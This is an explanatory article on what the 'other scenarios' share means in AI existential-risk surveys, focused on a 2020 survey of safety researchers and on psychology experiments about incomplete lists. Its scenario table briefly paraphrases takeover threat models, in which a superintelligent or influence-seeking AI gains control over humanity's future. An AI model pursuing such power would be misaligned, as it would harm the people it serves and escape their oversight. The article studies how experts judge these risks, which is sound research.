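# "Other scenarios" in AI risk surveys as a measure of recognized unawareness

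## What an answer of "other" can mean

In some surveys, experts on artificial intelligence (AI) judge what form a catastrophe caused by AI would most likely take. They suppose that such a catastrophe has happened and divide 100% among several described possibilities. No such list is complete, so the last answer is usually "other scenarios", or something close to it, for everything the list leaves out.

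Respondents can give a large share to "other" because they think much of the danger has not been described yet, but they can also do so for other reasons, some of which have nothing to do with unknown dangers. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports a median of 20% for "other" among the AI safety and governance researchers surveyed in August 2020, more than for any of the five scenarios it described.

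### Threat models, shares and the catch-all option

A **threat model**, or **risk scenario**, is a description of how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* treats the two terms as equivalent. Rohin Shah uses a stricter definition in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. His threat models combine a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, with a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A questionnaire entry has to be much shorter, so respondents must decide for themselves how much it covers, and two careful people may decide differently.

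A **listed scenario** is one that the survey names and describes to respondents. The **catch-all option** is the answer that covers every other scenario. The **residual** is the probability a respondent gives to the catch-all option.

Unless stated otherwise, a residual is a conditional probability: it concerns only the cases in which an AI catastrophe has occurred. The conditional probability of a scenario is the probability of a catastrophe through that scenario, divided by the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind:

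P(scenario | catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through that scenario) / P(catastrophe)

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of one through war. War then has a share of 30%. If the scenarios do not overlap and the catch-all option covers the rest, the shares add up to 100%, however likely the respondent thinks a catastrophe is.

### Being unaware, and knowing it

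**Unawareness** of a possibility means not having conceived of it. Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) distinguishes this from lacking information about which events will happen. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) gives a historical example. When Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. Global warming from coal played no part in the decision-makers' reasoning, not even as an improbable outcome, so they missed one of the best arguments for their own choice.

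Someone who has considered a possibility and dismissed it would bet differently from someone who is unaware of it. If she thinks an event is impossible, she ignores any prize that depends on it happening, but she values a prize that depends on it not happening, because she regards that prize as certain. A person who is unaware of the event ignores both prizes, which is how Schipper characterizes unawareness in terms of preferences. In a survey, a respondent who has dismissed a scenario can give it a probability of 0% or 1%, but an unaware respondent can't give it any probability until someone describes it to her.

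The word "aware" is looser in ordinary use. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes between attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. A respondent may have read about a scenario years ago and fail to think of it while filling in a form. Steele and Stefánsson count such lapses as limited awareness because they study decisions, and a person deciding leaves out a forgotten possibility just as they leave out an inconceivable one. The stricter sense is more useful for a survey, because a reminder is enough to correct a lapse and adds nothing to what the field knows.

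People can also believe that there are relevant possibilities they have not conceived of, which is called **recognized unawareness**. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) constructs a logic in which a person can know that there is some fact they are unaware of without knowing which. A person can also have specific grounds for this belief. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) gives the example of an oil trader who can conceive of only two relevant contingencies, peace or war in the Middle East. She thinks the price in six months could be anything from $70 to $115 a barrel under peace, and anything from $85 to $130 under war. She can infer from the width of these ranges that her two contingencies leave out something that matters.

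Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief can support a numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, doubt it because a catch-all hypothesis has no content beyond "none of the above", so the considerations that normally guide a first probability don't apply to it. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that one can know a good deal about a possibility without knowing what it is. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else. Similarly, a physicist who has seen one theory after another fail has reason to be confident that some theory not yet formulated will replace the present ones.

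The reply applies reasonably well to AI surveys, since a respondent can consider how often researchers have come up with new threat models in the past. That record supports a rough figure at best, and two people could defensibly answer 10% and 30% from it.

### Three things in one number

A residual can include **known unlisted scenarios**, which the respondent has in mind but the survey does not list. It can also include an allowance for **unimagined scenarios**, which she has not conceived of and can refer to only as "something else". In draft guidance on assessing risk at nuclear power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws the same distinction between phenomena that nobody has recognized and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for including. Both make an assessment incomplete, but only the unrecognized phenomena are impossible to list.

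Finally, an answer of "other" can reflect error or a poor fit between a scenario and the listed categories. For example, a state might start a war with AI-enabled weapons and then lose control of them. This catastrophe belongs under both "war" and "loss of control". A respondent who has to choose one category may pick either, or may decide that the mixture is something different and put it under "other". Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were not cleanly mutually exclusive.

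Rounding can have a similar effect. A respondent who gives each of five listed scenarios 15% must give the remaining 25% to "other", whether or not she has any view about unlisted dangers. Some opinions also can't be recorded on the form. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly zero has no conditional probabilities to report, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. If the form requires an answer, she may choose "other" for convenience.

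The number alone gives little information about what a respondent means by "other". Suppose a survey lists takeover by an AI system, war and misuse, and an economist and an engineer both answer 20% for "other".

The economist has a specific danger in mind. She has read *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down economic and political structures until society passes a critical threshold. She gives the accumulative route 19%. She thinks researchers have described nearly everything that could go wrong, so she leaves 1% for the rest.

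The engineer cannot name a scenario outside the list, but he has watched new threat models appear for years and expects more, so his whole 20% is an allowance for things he has not imagined. Unlike the economist, who is confident that the field's work is almost complete, he thinks much of it remains to be done.

If the next survey lists the accumulative scenario, the economist moves her 19% there, leaving 1% for "other". The engineer had not thought of this scenario but finds it plausible, so he gives it 4% and keeps 16% for "other". Their average residual falls from 20% to 8.5%. The economist never worried much about unimagined dangers and the engineer has barely changed his mind, but a reader might conclude from the drop that experts have become much less worried about such dangers.

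### Share and absolute probability

A residual expressed as a share also depends on how the respondent rates the listed scenarios. The absolute probability of a catastrophe through an unlisted scenario is the residual multiplied by the total probability of an AI catastrophe. If a respondent puts the total at 10% and the residual at 20%, that probability is 2%. If the respondent later raises the total to 20% and lowers the residual to 15%, it rises to 3%, even though the share for "other" has fallen.

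The share can even fall when her estimate of the unlisted dangers stays the same. Suppose she assigns 8% to catastrophe through the listed scenarios and 2% to catastrophe through anything else. If bad news about a listed scenario leads her to double the 8% to 16%, the total rises from 10% to 18%, and the share for "other" drops from 20% to about 11%. Researchers can't detect this from conditional shares alone. They would also need each respondent's estimate of the total risk, and they would have to multiply it by that respondent's share before taking a median, since the product of two medians is not generally the median of the products.

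### When somebody names a new scenario

A newly named scenario can change a respondent's figures in several ways. One is **splitting off**, where a scenario previously covered by "other" gets its own place on the list, and probability moves from "other" to the new entry. The equivalent in de Canson's example is the recipient of the book realizing that it might be a collection of short stories, rather than a novel or poetry.

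Alternatively, the new scenario may refine one already on the list, as when the recipient realizes that a book of poems could be in verse or in prose. Any probability it receives comes out of the older entry, so there is no reason to change the probability of "other". Whether a scenario is a refinement or a rival can depend on how the respondent reads the list. Someone who reads an entry on "gradual loss of control" broadly will file the accumulative route under it, while someone who takes that entry to be about misaligned AI systems will not.

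A new scenario can also raise the total probability of catastrophe. If the respondent recognizes a danger she had not allowed for, she gives it probability she had previously assigned to futures without a catastrophe.

The residual may also decline less than expected. If a new scenario surprises a respondent, she may conclude, like the pessimistic physicist, that her field has overlooked more than she had assumed, and assign more probability to the scenarios still unidentified.

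### The fixed-baseline residual

Survey authors add scenarios to their lists over time, so residuals from different years cover different sets of scenarios. To correct for this, the **fixed-baseline residual** adds the current residual to the current shares of all scenarios that survey authors have split off from it since a chosen baseline list.

Suppose "other" receives 20% on the baseline list. A later list includes a scenario that was previously part of "other". The new scenario receives 6%, and "other" receives 13%. The fixed-baseline residual is 13% + 6% = 19%. The plain residual has dropped by seven points, of which six moved to the newly named scenario and one moved to the scenarios on the original list.

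If a later survey splits a second scenario off from "other", all the shares in the calculation come from that survey's year. With 9% for "other", 4% for the newest scenario and 5% for the one split off earlier, the figure is 18%. The calculation does not use the 6% that the earlier scenario once received.

The current residual measures the probability respondents leave outside today's list. The fixed-baseline residual measures the probability they place outside the original list, including on scenarios that have since been named. The table shows different ways one respondent, who starts with a total risk of 10% and a residual of 20%, could react to the same new entry. Shares are in whole percentages.

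| Reaction to the new entry | Total risk | Original scenarios | New entry | "Other" | Fixed-baseline residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new entry | 10% | 80% | – | 20% | 20% |
| Takes it from "other" | 10% | 80% | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| Takes it from an original scenario it refines | 10% | 74% | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Adds it to the total risk | 10.6% | 75% | 6% | 19% | 25% |

An entry that refines a listed scenario does not count toward the fixed-baseline residual, because "other" never covered it. Whoever calculates the residual therefore has to decide whether each addition came from "other" or from a scenario already on the list. This will sometimes be a judgement call, because the descriptions are short and respondents draw the borders between scenarios differently.

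A consistent respondent who learns nothing new about the dangers keeps the fixed-baseline residual constant, because the probability of a whole equals the sum of the probabilities of its non-overlapping parts (additivity). Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the general case, in which the old catch-all splits into a new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The philosopher John Earman, whom they discuss, spoke of new theories being "shaven off" from the catch-all, and objected that this leaves less and less probability for each later theory. In a survey, the plain residual shrinks for the same reason as the list grows, even if respondents think there is as much left to discover as before.

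The economist had the accumulative scenario in mind all along, so constancy applies to her strictly, and she has no reason to change anything but the label when she sees the scenario in print. The engineer had not thought of it, so he may change his probability once he learns what the "something else" might be. Steele and Stefánsson argue for a weaker requirement in cases like his. In their example, a person assigns 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some weather she cannot specify. After learning what the unspecified weather is, she may settle on a figure above or below 0.2, but she should not expect in advance to move in either direction. If she did, she should already have changed her figure.

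## The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the survey that produced the 20% figure in August 2020. They published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021. For years, discussion of AI catastrophe had centered on scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics had challenged these scenarios, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. Clarke and colleagues wanted to know which scenarios researchers found most likely, so that the field could decide which to study in more detail.

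Of the 135 people invited to take the survey, 75 (56%) responded. Most of those invited worked at organizations concerned with AI safety or governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and some were independent researchers. Few surveys have covered this group. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, includes only one other. That survey received 44 responses and asked how likely a very bad outcome was, but did not ask respondents to choose among scenarios.

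### The question and the list

Clarke and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition covers catastrophes that AI causes directly and those that would not have happened without AI. It also covers futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

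Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had occurred and estimated the probability of five scenarios. The first came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and two came from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. For war and misuse, the survey referred respondents to work by Allan Dafoe (2018) and Holden Karnofsky (2016).

| Scenario | Description, in paraphrase |
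|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The future then contains very little of what humans value. |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence. Once these are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
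| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. Cases where either scenario above also occurs do not count. |
| War | Developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without them. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. |
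| Misuse | One or more actors cause a catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI does not count. |

The sixth option was "other scenarios". The summary gives no description of it and no instruction on whether respondents should allow for dangers they had not thought of.

Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions. The "other" option therefore covered every less prominent scenario, including ones that many respondents may have known well. Fewer scenarios would have fallen under "other" if the list had been chosen for completeness.

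The name of the first scenario may also have affected the answers. It was named after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios, and the authors concluded that this was probably a mistake. Respondents who thought of the whole book would have interpreted the scenario more broadly than its description, and would have had less reason to use "other".

### Results

The listed scenarios received similar shares on average, and "other" received more than any of them.

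| | Each listed scenario | "Other scenarios" | Even split over six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% to 12.5% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Mean | 15% to 18% | 25% | 16.7% |

Respondents with no opinion might divide their probability evenly among the six options, which would give "other" 16.7%. The median is 3.3 percentage points above that, and the mean is 8.3 points above it. Giving "other" 20% is therefore weaker evidence of concern about unlisted dangers than it would be with twenty options, where an even split gives 5%.

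Few respondents can have split their probability evenly, however. Of the 75, 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. About half gave at least two scenarios 5% or less. Every listed scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The averages are similar because respondents disagreed about which scenarios were likely, and their differences largely canceled out. A weaker pull toward an even split, which psychologists have found in experiments with incomplete lists, could still have influenced very uneven answers.

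The authors used the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between individual answers and the mean, to measure disagreement. It was between 9 and 18 percentage points for every option, including "other". For comparison, they noted that it would be about 28 points if respondents were split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The middle half of the answers spanned a range 15 to 31 points wide, depending on the option. For "Superintelligence", that range was 5% to 20%.

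Respondents also had little confidence in their own figures. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (certainty like that about a fair die). This rating covers the answers as a whole, so a low rating does not by itself indicate recognized unawareness. A respondent can be very unsure how to divide probability between war and misuse while believing that the list of scenarios is nearly complete.

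### Why the figures do not add up to 100%

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians can total less than 100% even when each respondent's answers total 100%, so the shortfall doesn't mean that respondents left probability unassigned. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two. The median for each scenario is 10%, so the medians total only 30%. A median doesn't depend on how far the high answers are above it, and most options in this survey had a few very high answers.

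The same effect appears for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control ("Superintelligence" and the two parts of *What failure looks like*). Their separate medians total at most 37.5%, but when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's three answers and took the median of the totals, they got 50%.

The means, however, must total 100% if every respondent answers every question and each set of answers totals 100%. The published ranges allow any total from 100% to 115%. The authors' unpublished paper gives means of 16% for "Superintelligence", 18% for part 1 of *What failure looks like* and 16% for part 2. With at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for "other", the total is at least 105%.

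The likely explanation is that different people answered different questions. In a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke explained that the team had asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. A skipped question is missing from the average and does not count as zero. An example with two respondents and three options shows the effect:

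| | Scenario A | Scenario B | "Other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Second respondent | 70% | skipped | 30% | 100% |
| Mean of the answers given | 55% | 40% | 25% | 120% |

If the skipped answer counted as zero, the mean for scenario B would be 20% and the total would be 100%. If the form accepted answers totaling more than 100%, overlapping scenarios could also add to the excess, because respondents could count the same catastrophe twice.

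Because the six means total more than 100%, the mean for "other" slightly overstates its share. Scaling them all down to total 100% would put "other" at 23% or 24%. This correction is rough because it assumes that skipping inflated every mean in the same proportion, but it leaves "other" well above an even split.

### The one-hour rule and the unimagined

The rule makes some sense for the listed scenarios because it excludes guesses by people who have barely considered them. But a demanding threshold can also bias the sample, as Clarke later noted in general terms, because people who have spent a long time on a scenario are more likely to take it seriously.

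The one-hour rule is much harder to apply to a catch-all option, because nobody can have spent an hour thinking about a scenario they have never conceived of. They can spend an hour thinking about whether the list is complete, but Clarke described the rule in terms of time spent on scenarios.

Consider a respondent who would give 60% to the listed scenarios she has studied, 25% to the listed scenarios she has not, and 15% to everything unlisted. She could follow the rule in several ways:

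- She could leave the unfamiliar scenarios blank and give "other" 15%. Her answers then total 75%.
- She could want her answers to total 100%, and put the missing 25% under "other". Her residual rises to 40%, although most of it belongs to scenarios on the list.
- She could decide that the rule also applies to "other", and skip it. Her 15% then disappears from the results.

If many respondents took the last course, those who did answer "other" would mostly be people who had thought at length about a specific unlisted scenario. The residual would then measure almost only known unlisted scenarios. The number of answers for each option would help show how common this was, but *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* does not give it.

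The rule also means the 20% is not a reliable upper limit on recognized unawareness. A respondent's allowance for unimagined scenarios usually can't exceed her residual, but a respondent who expects many unknown dangers and skips the question has no residual in the data. The median could therefore be too low as well as too high.

### What respondents wrote about "other"

Some respondents used a free-text field to describe the scenarios they had in mind. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, most of these had no public write-up, and researchers had explored the rest in less detail than the five scenarios the survey listed.

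This is the best evidence that part of the 20% consisted of scenarios that respondents knew of but the survey did not list. A respondent's colleagues may be unaware of the scenario she describes, so the field can learn from her description. Researchers can find such a scenario by talking to the person who thought of it, but finding one that nobody has conceived of requires new research.

Some of the comments also indicate that answers under "other" overlapped with the listed scenarios. At least a few respondents explicitly described their scenario as a variation on "Superintelligence" or on one of the parts of *What failure looks like*. A broad reading of those entries would have included these variations, but the respondents read the descriptions narrowly, perhaps because one detail seemed wrong, and so put the probability under "other".

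The comments do not show how large either part was. Only some respondents wrote one, and the summary does not connect the comments to the probabilities. The comments are also a biased sample of what respondents meant, because people with a specific scenario in mind have more to describe than people who merely expect surprises. Those who wrote detailed comments could be the only respondents who had anything specific in mind.

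Some respondents plausibly did allow for scenarios nobody had yet imagined. The authors point out that almost all the scenarios other than "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Many respondents must therefore have seen the list of serious threat models grow during their careers. 69% said they now gave "Superintelligence" a lower probability than in their first year in the field. The authors suggest that this may be because respondents had come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first, not because they had rejected the assumptions behind "Superintelligence".

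Someone with this experience could reasonably expect more additions and reserve probability for them, but the survey had no question about whether respondents had done so. A follow-up question about how much of their answer belonged to scenarios they could describe would have separated the two groups.

### Objections to the definition and the categories

After publication, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong noticed that the definition of catastrophe was broader than it looked. Suppose nobody has built artificial general intelligence by 2050, and a nuclear war that year destroys humanity's prospects, but an AI system with the right goals would have prevented it. The war then counts as a catastrophe due to AI, because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently.

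One of the authors replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, wrote under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that he remembered being unsure whether to count them. Schuett accepted the criticism. He guessed that most participants had not thought of these cases and that the effect on the results was small, though he acknowledged that Filan's experience showed it was not irrelevant.

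The ambiguity matters more for "other" than for the rest of the list, because none of the five scenarios covers this kind of war. The war scenario requires developments in AI to have made the conflict worse. Suppose a respondent puts the total risk at 10%, including 2% for unlisted scenarios, so her residual is 20%. If she then includes a 2% chance of catastrophes that better AI would have prevented, the total becomes 12% and the unlisted part 4%. Her residual rises to 33%, although she has not found any new danger or become more worried about unknown ones.

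Futures in which humanity survives but uses AI badly raise a similar problem. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) describes a "lame" future, in which people use AI to lock in values or institutions that turn out to be poor choices for a very long time. Such a future falls under the 2020 definition, but it involves no war or hostile AI and may involve no misuse, so a respondent who considered it likely had to put it under "other" or stretch one of the listed descriptions to fit.

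Another commenter objected to combining harm from too much AI with harm from too little. The remedies differ, since one may call for stopping AI research and the other for funding it. An author answered that both involve bad decisions about AI, and that the survey was about threat models, not what to do. That answer is adequate for the authors' purpose, but separating the two would have made the residual easier to interpret, because readers will naturally assume the 20% refers to unfamiliar ways for AI to do harm.

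Several respondents complained that the scenarios overlapped. The descriptions rule out only some of the overlaps. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* excludes cases that belong to the other two takeover scenarios, and misuse excludes certain wars, but there is no rule for a case that fits both "Superintelligence" and part 2. The authors had struggled with this before the launch, when they tested the form on about ten people, who explained their reasoning on a call as they filled it in. One tester would suggest changing how mutually exclusive the scenarios were, and the next would suggest reversing the change.

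In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riché, used the shares to compare the importance of different research areas. Clarke advised against this because the scenarios overlap, the respondents were uncertain, and the scenarios don't match research areas in a simple way. Riché thought the overlaps were fairly small, especially between the three takeover scenarios on one side and war and misuse on the other. Even if he is right about those overlaps, the comments describing variations on listed scenarios are evidence that respondents drew the borders between the listed scenarios and "other" in different places.

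Clarke came to think that most of the questions had required more precision than the concepts allowed. Two people could interpret a scenario differently and give figures that looked comparable, and no one would notice. Clarke recommended that future surveys use more open questions, or that researchers be interviewed instead. The field is small enough that interviewing a good part of it would be practical, and an interviewer could ask what a respondent meant by "other".

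### Horizon scanning, reception and unpublished results

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives the high share for "other" as one of three reasons to investigate scenarios more closely, along with the disagreement among researchers and their low confidence. It proposes analyzing the existing scenarios in more detail and trying to come up with new ones, including through more horizon scanning, a systematic search for dangers that people have overlooked.

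The residual supports both kinds of work but doesn't show which to prioritize. If most of it stands for scenarios that respondents already had in mind, the easiest next step is to have them write those scenarios up. Horizon scanning becomes more valuable if most of it is an allowance for scenarios they hadn't imagined. The authors did not claim to know which was the case. They warned that the disagreement might be hard to resolve, since it had survived earlier attempts at discussion, though they thought people had made little effort so far.

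Readers paid more attention to the listed scenarios than to "other". Scott Alexander's review of the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), mentions that "other" was rated higher than the rest but does not try to explain why. He mainly concludes that concern had spread well beyond the superintelligence scenario, and that people in the field did not agree on what would go wrong. He also reports that respondents worried slightly more about the dangers closest to their own work. For example, people in government and policy gave higher figures for war and misuse, roughly 15% against 10%.

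The unpublished paper that Alexander drew on also contains estimates of the total risk. The median respondent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the two medians would put the chance of a catastrophe through an unlisted scenario at 2%, but a sound figure has to be calculated respondent by respondent. The three authors had promised respondents that nobody else would see the individual answers, so others can't do this calculation or check whether the people who gave "other" a large share were also the most worried about AI overall.

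## Experiments on causes left off a list

Everyone who took the 2020 survey saw the same five scenarios, so their answers can't show whether they allowed enough for what the list left out. Psychologists have tested this with everyday problems such as cars that won't start and patients with abdominal pain. They give some people a full list of causes and others the same list with several removed. On the short list, "other" also covers the removed causes, so it should receive their probability as well as its own, but it usually receives much less.

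### Cars that fail to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to break a failure down into its possible causes. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start and had seven main branches, including one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two shorter versions, each missing three branches.

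| Branch | Full list | First short list | Second short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge too low | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
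| Consistent figure for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the full-list shares of the removed branches to the original 7.8%. On the first short list, "all other problems" should have gained 39 percentage points but gained only 6.2, or 16% of that. On the second it gained 28% of what it should have, even though that list left out the battery, which is probably the first thing many drivers would suspect. Most of the missing probability went to the branches the students could still see.

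Professional mechanics did better, but when three branches were missing from their tree, their estimate for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. Asking people to think about the tree's completeness helped only partly. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

The consistent figures in the table are the answers that would have made the groups agree. They don't measure how often real cars break down for these reasons, and the group with the full list could itself have been wrong.

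### Why "other" receives too little

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found the same bias in managers from the hospitality industry, in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Having people come up with additional causes before judging reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Russo later returned to the question of what causes the bias. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

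- **Availability:** people find it harder to recall causes they can't see on the page, and so underestimate them.
- **Ambiguity:** people stretch the remaining branches to cover the missing ones. Someone whose tree has no ignition branch might count a faulty spark plug under "other engine problems".
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, so anything missing must be rare.

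To tell these apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and used a separate task to observe which causes people generated.

A low residual in an AI survey would mean something different under each explanation. If availability is responsible, respondents have forgotten scenarios they know about, and a reminder would raise their figure. If ambiguity is responsible, they have counted those scenarios under a listed entry, so only the label is wrong. Ambiguity can also make a residual too large, as in 2020, when some respondents put variations on listed scenarios under "other". If credibility is responsible, respondents are partly repeating the survey authors' opinion. That might be reasonable when the authors have chosen the most likely scenarios, but they chose the 2020 list for prominence.

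Asking respondents for more examples to counter a lapse of memory, as Dubé-Rioux and Russo did, can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir (2000) found that people who had to generate more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a lower share than people who had to generate fewer. Those asked for more found the task hard, and took the difficulty as a sign that few reasons were left.

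In Ofir's later experiments, people who knew relatively little about the subject judged by how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more judged by the reasons they recalled. Asking survey respondents for five unlisted AI scenarios could therefore raise the residual of a specialist who thinks of five good ones and lower the residual of a newcomer who struggles after two.

### Support theory and the unpacking effect

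*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed a general account of such errors. In this account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and usually judge a more detailed description more likely, even though probability theory requires two descriptions of the same event to have the same probability. For example, people give "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" a higher probability than "death from natural causes", though the two mean the same thing. This tendency is called the **unpacking effect**.

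The theory assigns every description a level of support, which is how strong the case for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of description A, when the only alternative is B, is its share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Spelling out the parts of A tends to raise its support, and the support of the parts judged separately can be higher still.

For one hypothetical respondent, the listed AI scenarios have a combined support of 8 and "other" has a support of 2, so she gives "other" 2/10, or 20%. The next survey lists two scenarios that were previously part of "other". She has read about both before, but seeing them in print makes them more vivid, so each has a support of 1.5, and what remains of "other" has a support of 1. The total is now 12, so she gives each newly listed scenario 12.5% and "other" 8.3%.

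Her plain residual has dropped from 20% to 8.3%, and her fixed-baseline residual, which includes the two new entries, has risen from 20% to 33.3%, although she hasn't learned of any new danger. A reader who saw only the plain residual would think she had become less worried about dangers outside the original list, and one who saw only the fixed-baseline residual would think the opposite.

Doctors have shown the same pattern with a list of possible diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

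| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| "None of the above" on the short list, or the same possibilities on the long list | 50% | 69% |

Pain in that part of the abdomen is a classic symptom of appendicitis, so the doctors with the short list almost certainly knew of that possibility. Many probably thought of it, since "none of the above" got half of the probability. They still gave appendicitis and the other causes missing from their list 19 percentage points less than their colleagues did, and their estimate for gastroenteritis was almost twice as high.

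One objection is that respondents who are asked about a particular disease may infer from the question that it is a serious candidate. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this could contribute but give reasons why it can't explain everything. If people overrated whatever they were asked about, their estimates for two opposite outcomes would total more than 100%. In a test with 149 medical students, half judged the chance that a heart attack patient would survive a hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. Tversky and Koehler asked people what percentage of couples had a number of children equal to the last digit of the respondent's own phone number, so that the choice of number couldn't be a hint. The answers for the different digits still totaled more than 100%.

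With more than two outcomes, probabilities judged separately can total well over 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each to estimate the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages totaled 164%, although the physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. Every group's average was also higher than the frequency of its outcome in the medical literature.

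This last result is a reason not to treat the longer list as the correct one. Naming a possibility can remind people of something they forgot, but it can also lead them to overrate it. In a survey where the answers must total 100%, people who overrate one scenario have less probability to give the rest of the list, and "other" is easy to reduce because it has no details that make it seem likely.

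### Partition dependence

The number of options also affects the probabilities people give, even when the options don't remind them of anything. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by dividing probability evenly over the options, then adjust too little for what they believe. As a result, their answers stay too close to an even split over whatever options they are shown, which is called **partition dependence**.

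An even split gives "other" 16.7% on the six-option list from 2020, but only 10% on a list with ten options. A respondent who adjusts too little will therefore tend to report a lower residual on the longer list. A simple way to write this is as a weighted average:

reported share = (1 − w) × believed share + w × even-split share

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for someone who reports exactly what she believes to 1 for someone who ignores her beliefs. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) uses a fuller version of this model to estimate and correct the bias in questionnaires that experts complete online or in a workbook. That version also allows for the influence of earlier answers on later ones.

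In Fox and Clemen's five studies, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but leading experts in decision analysis, who study how to assign probabilities, were also susceptible. Fox and Clemen concluded that availability, ambiguity and the wish to give the answer the researcher seems to expect could not fully explain their results.

Partition dependence cannot fully account for the results with cars either. On the full list, the three removed branches and "all other problems" are four of the seven options, so an even split gives them 57.1%. On a short list, "all other problems" is one of four options, so it gets 25%. Students who ignored what they knew about cars and split their answers evenly would therefore have produced a gap of 32.1 points between the lists, but the actual gaps were 32.8 and 38.4 points. Something else, such as forgotten causes, must have added to the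 effect.

The doctors' answers fit either explanation. "None of the above" was one of three options on the short list, and the same possibilities took up four of the six options on the long list. An even split across the options would have raised those possibilities' share from 33.3% to 66.7%, so a moderate tendency toward an even split is enough to produce the observed rise from 50% to 69%.

### Whether the effect replicates

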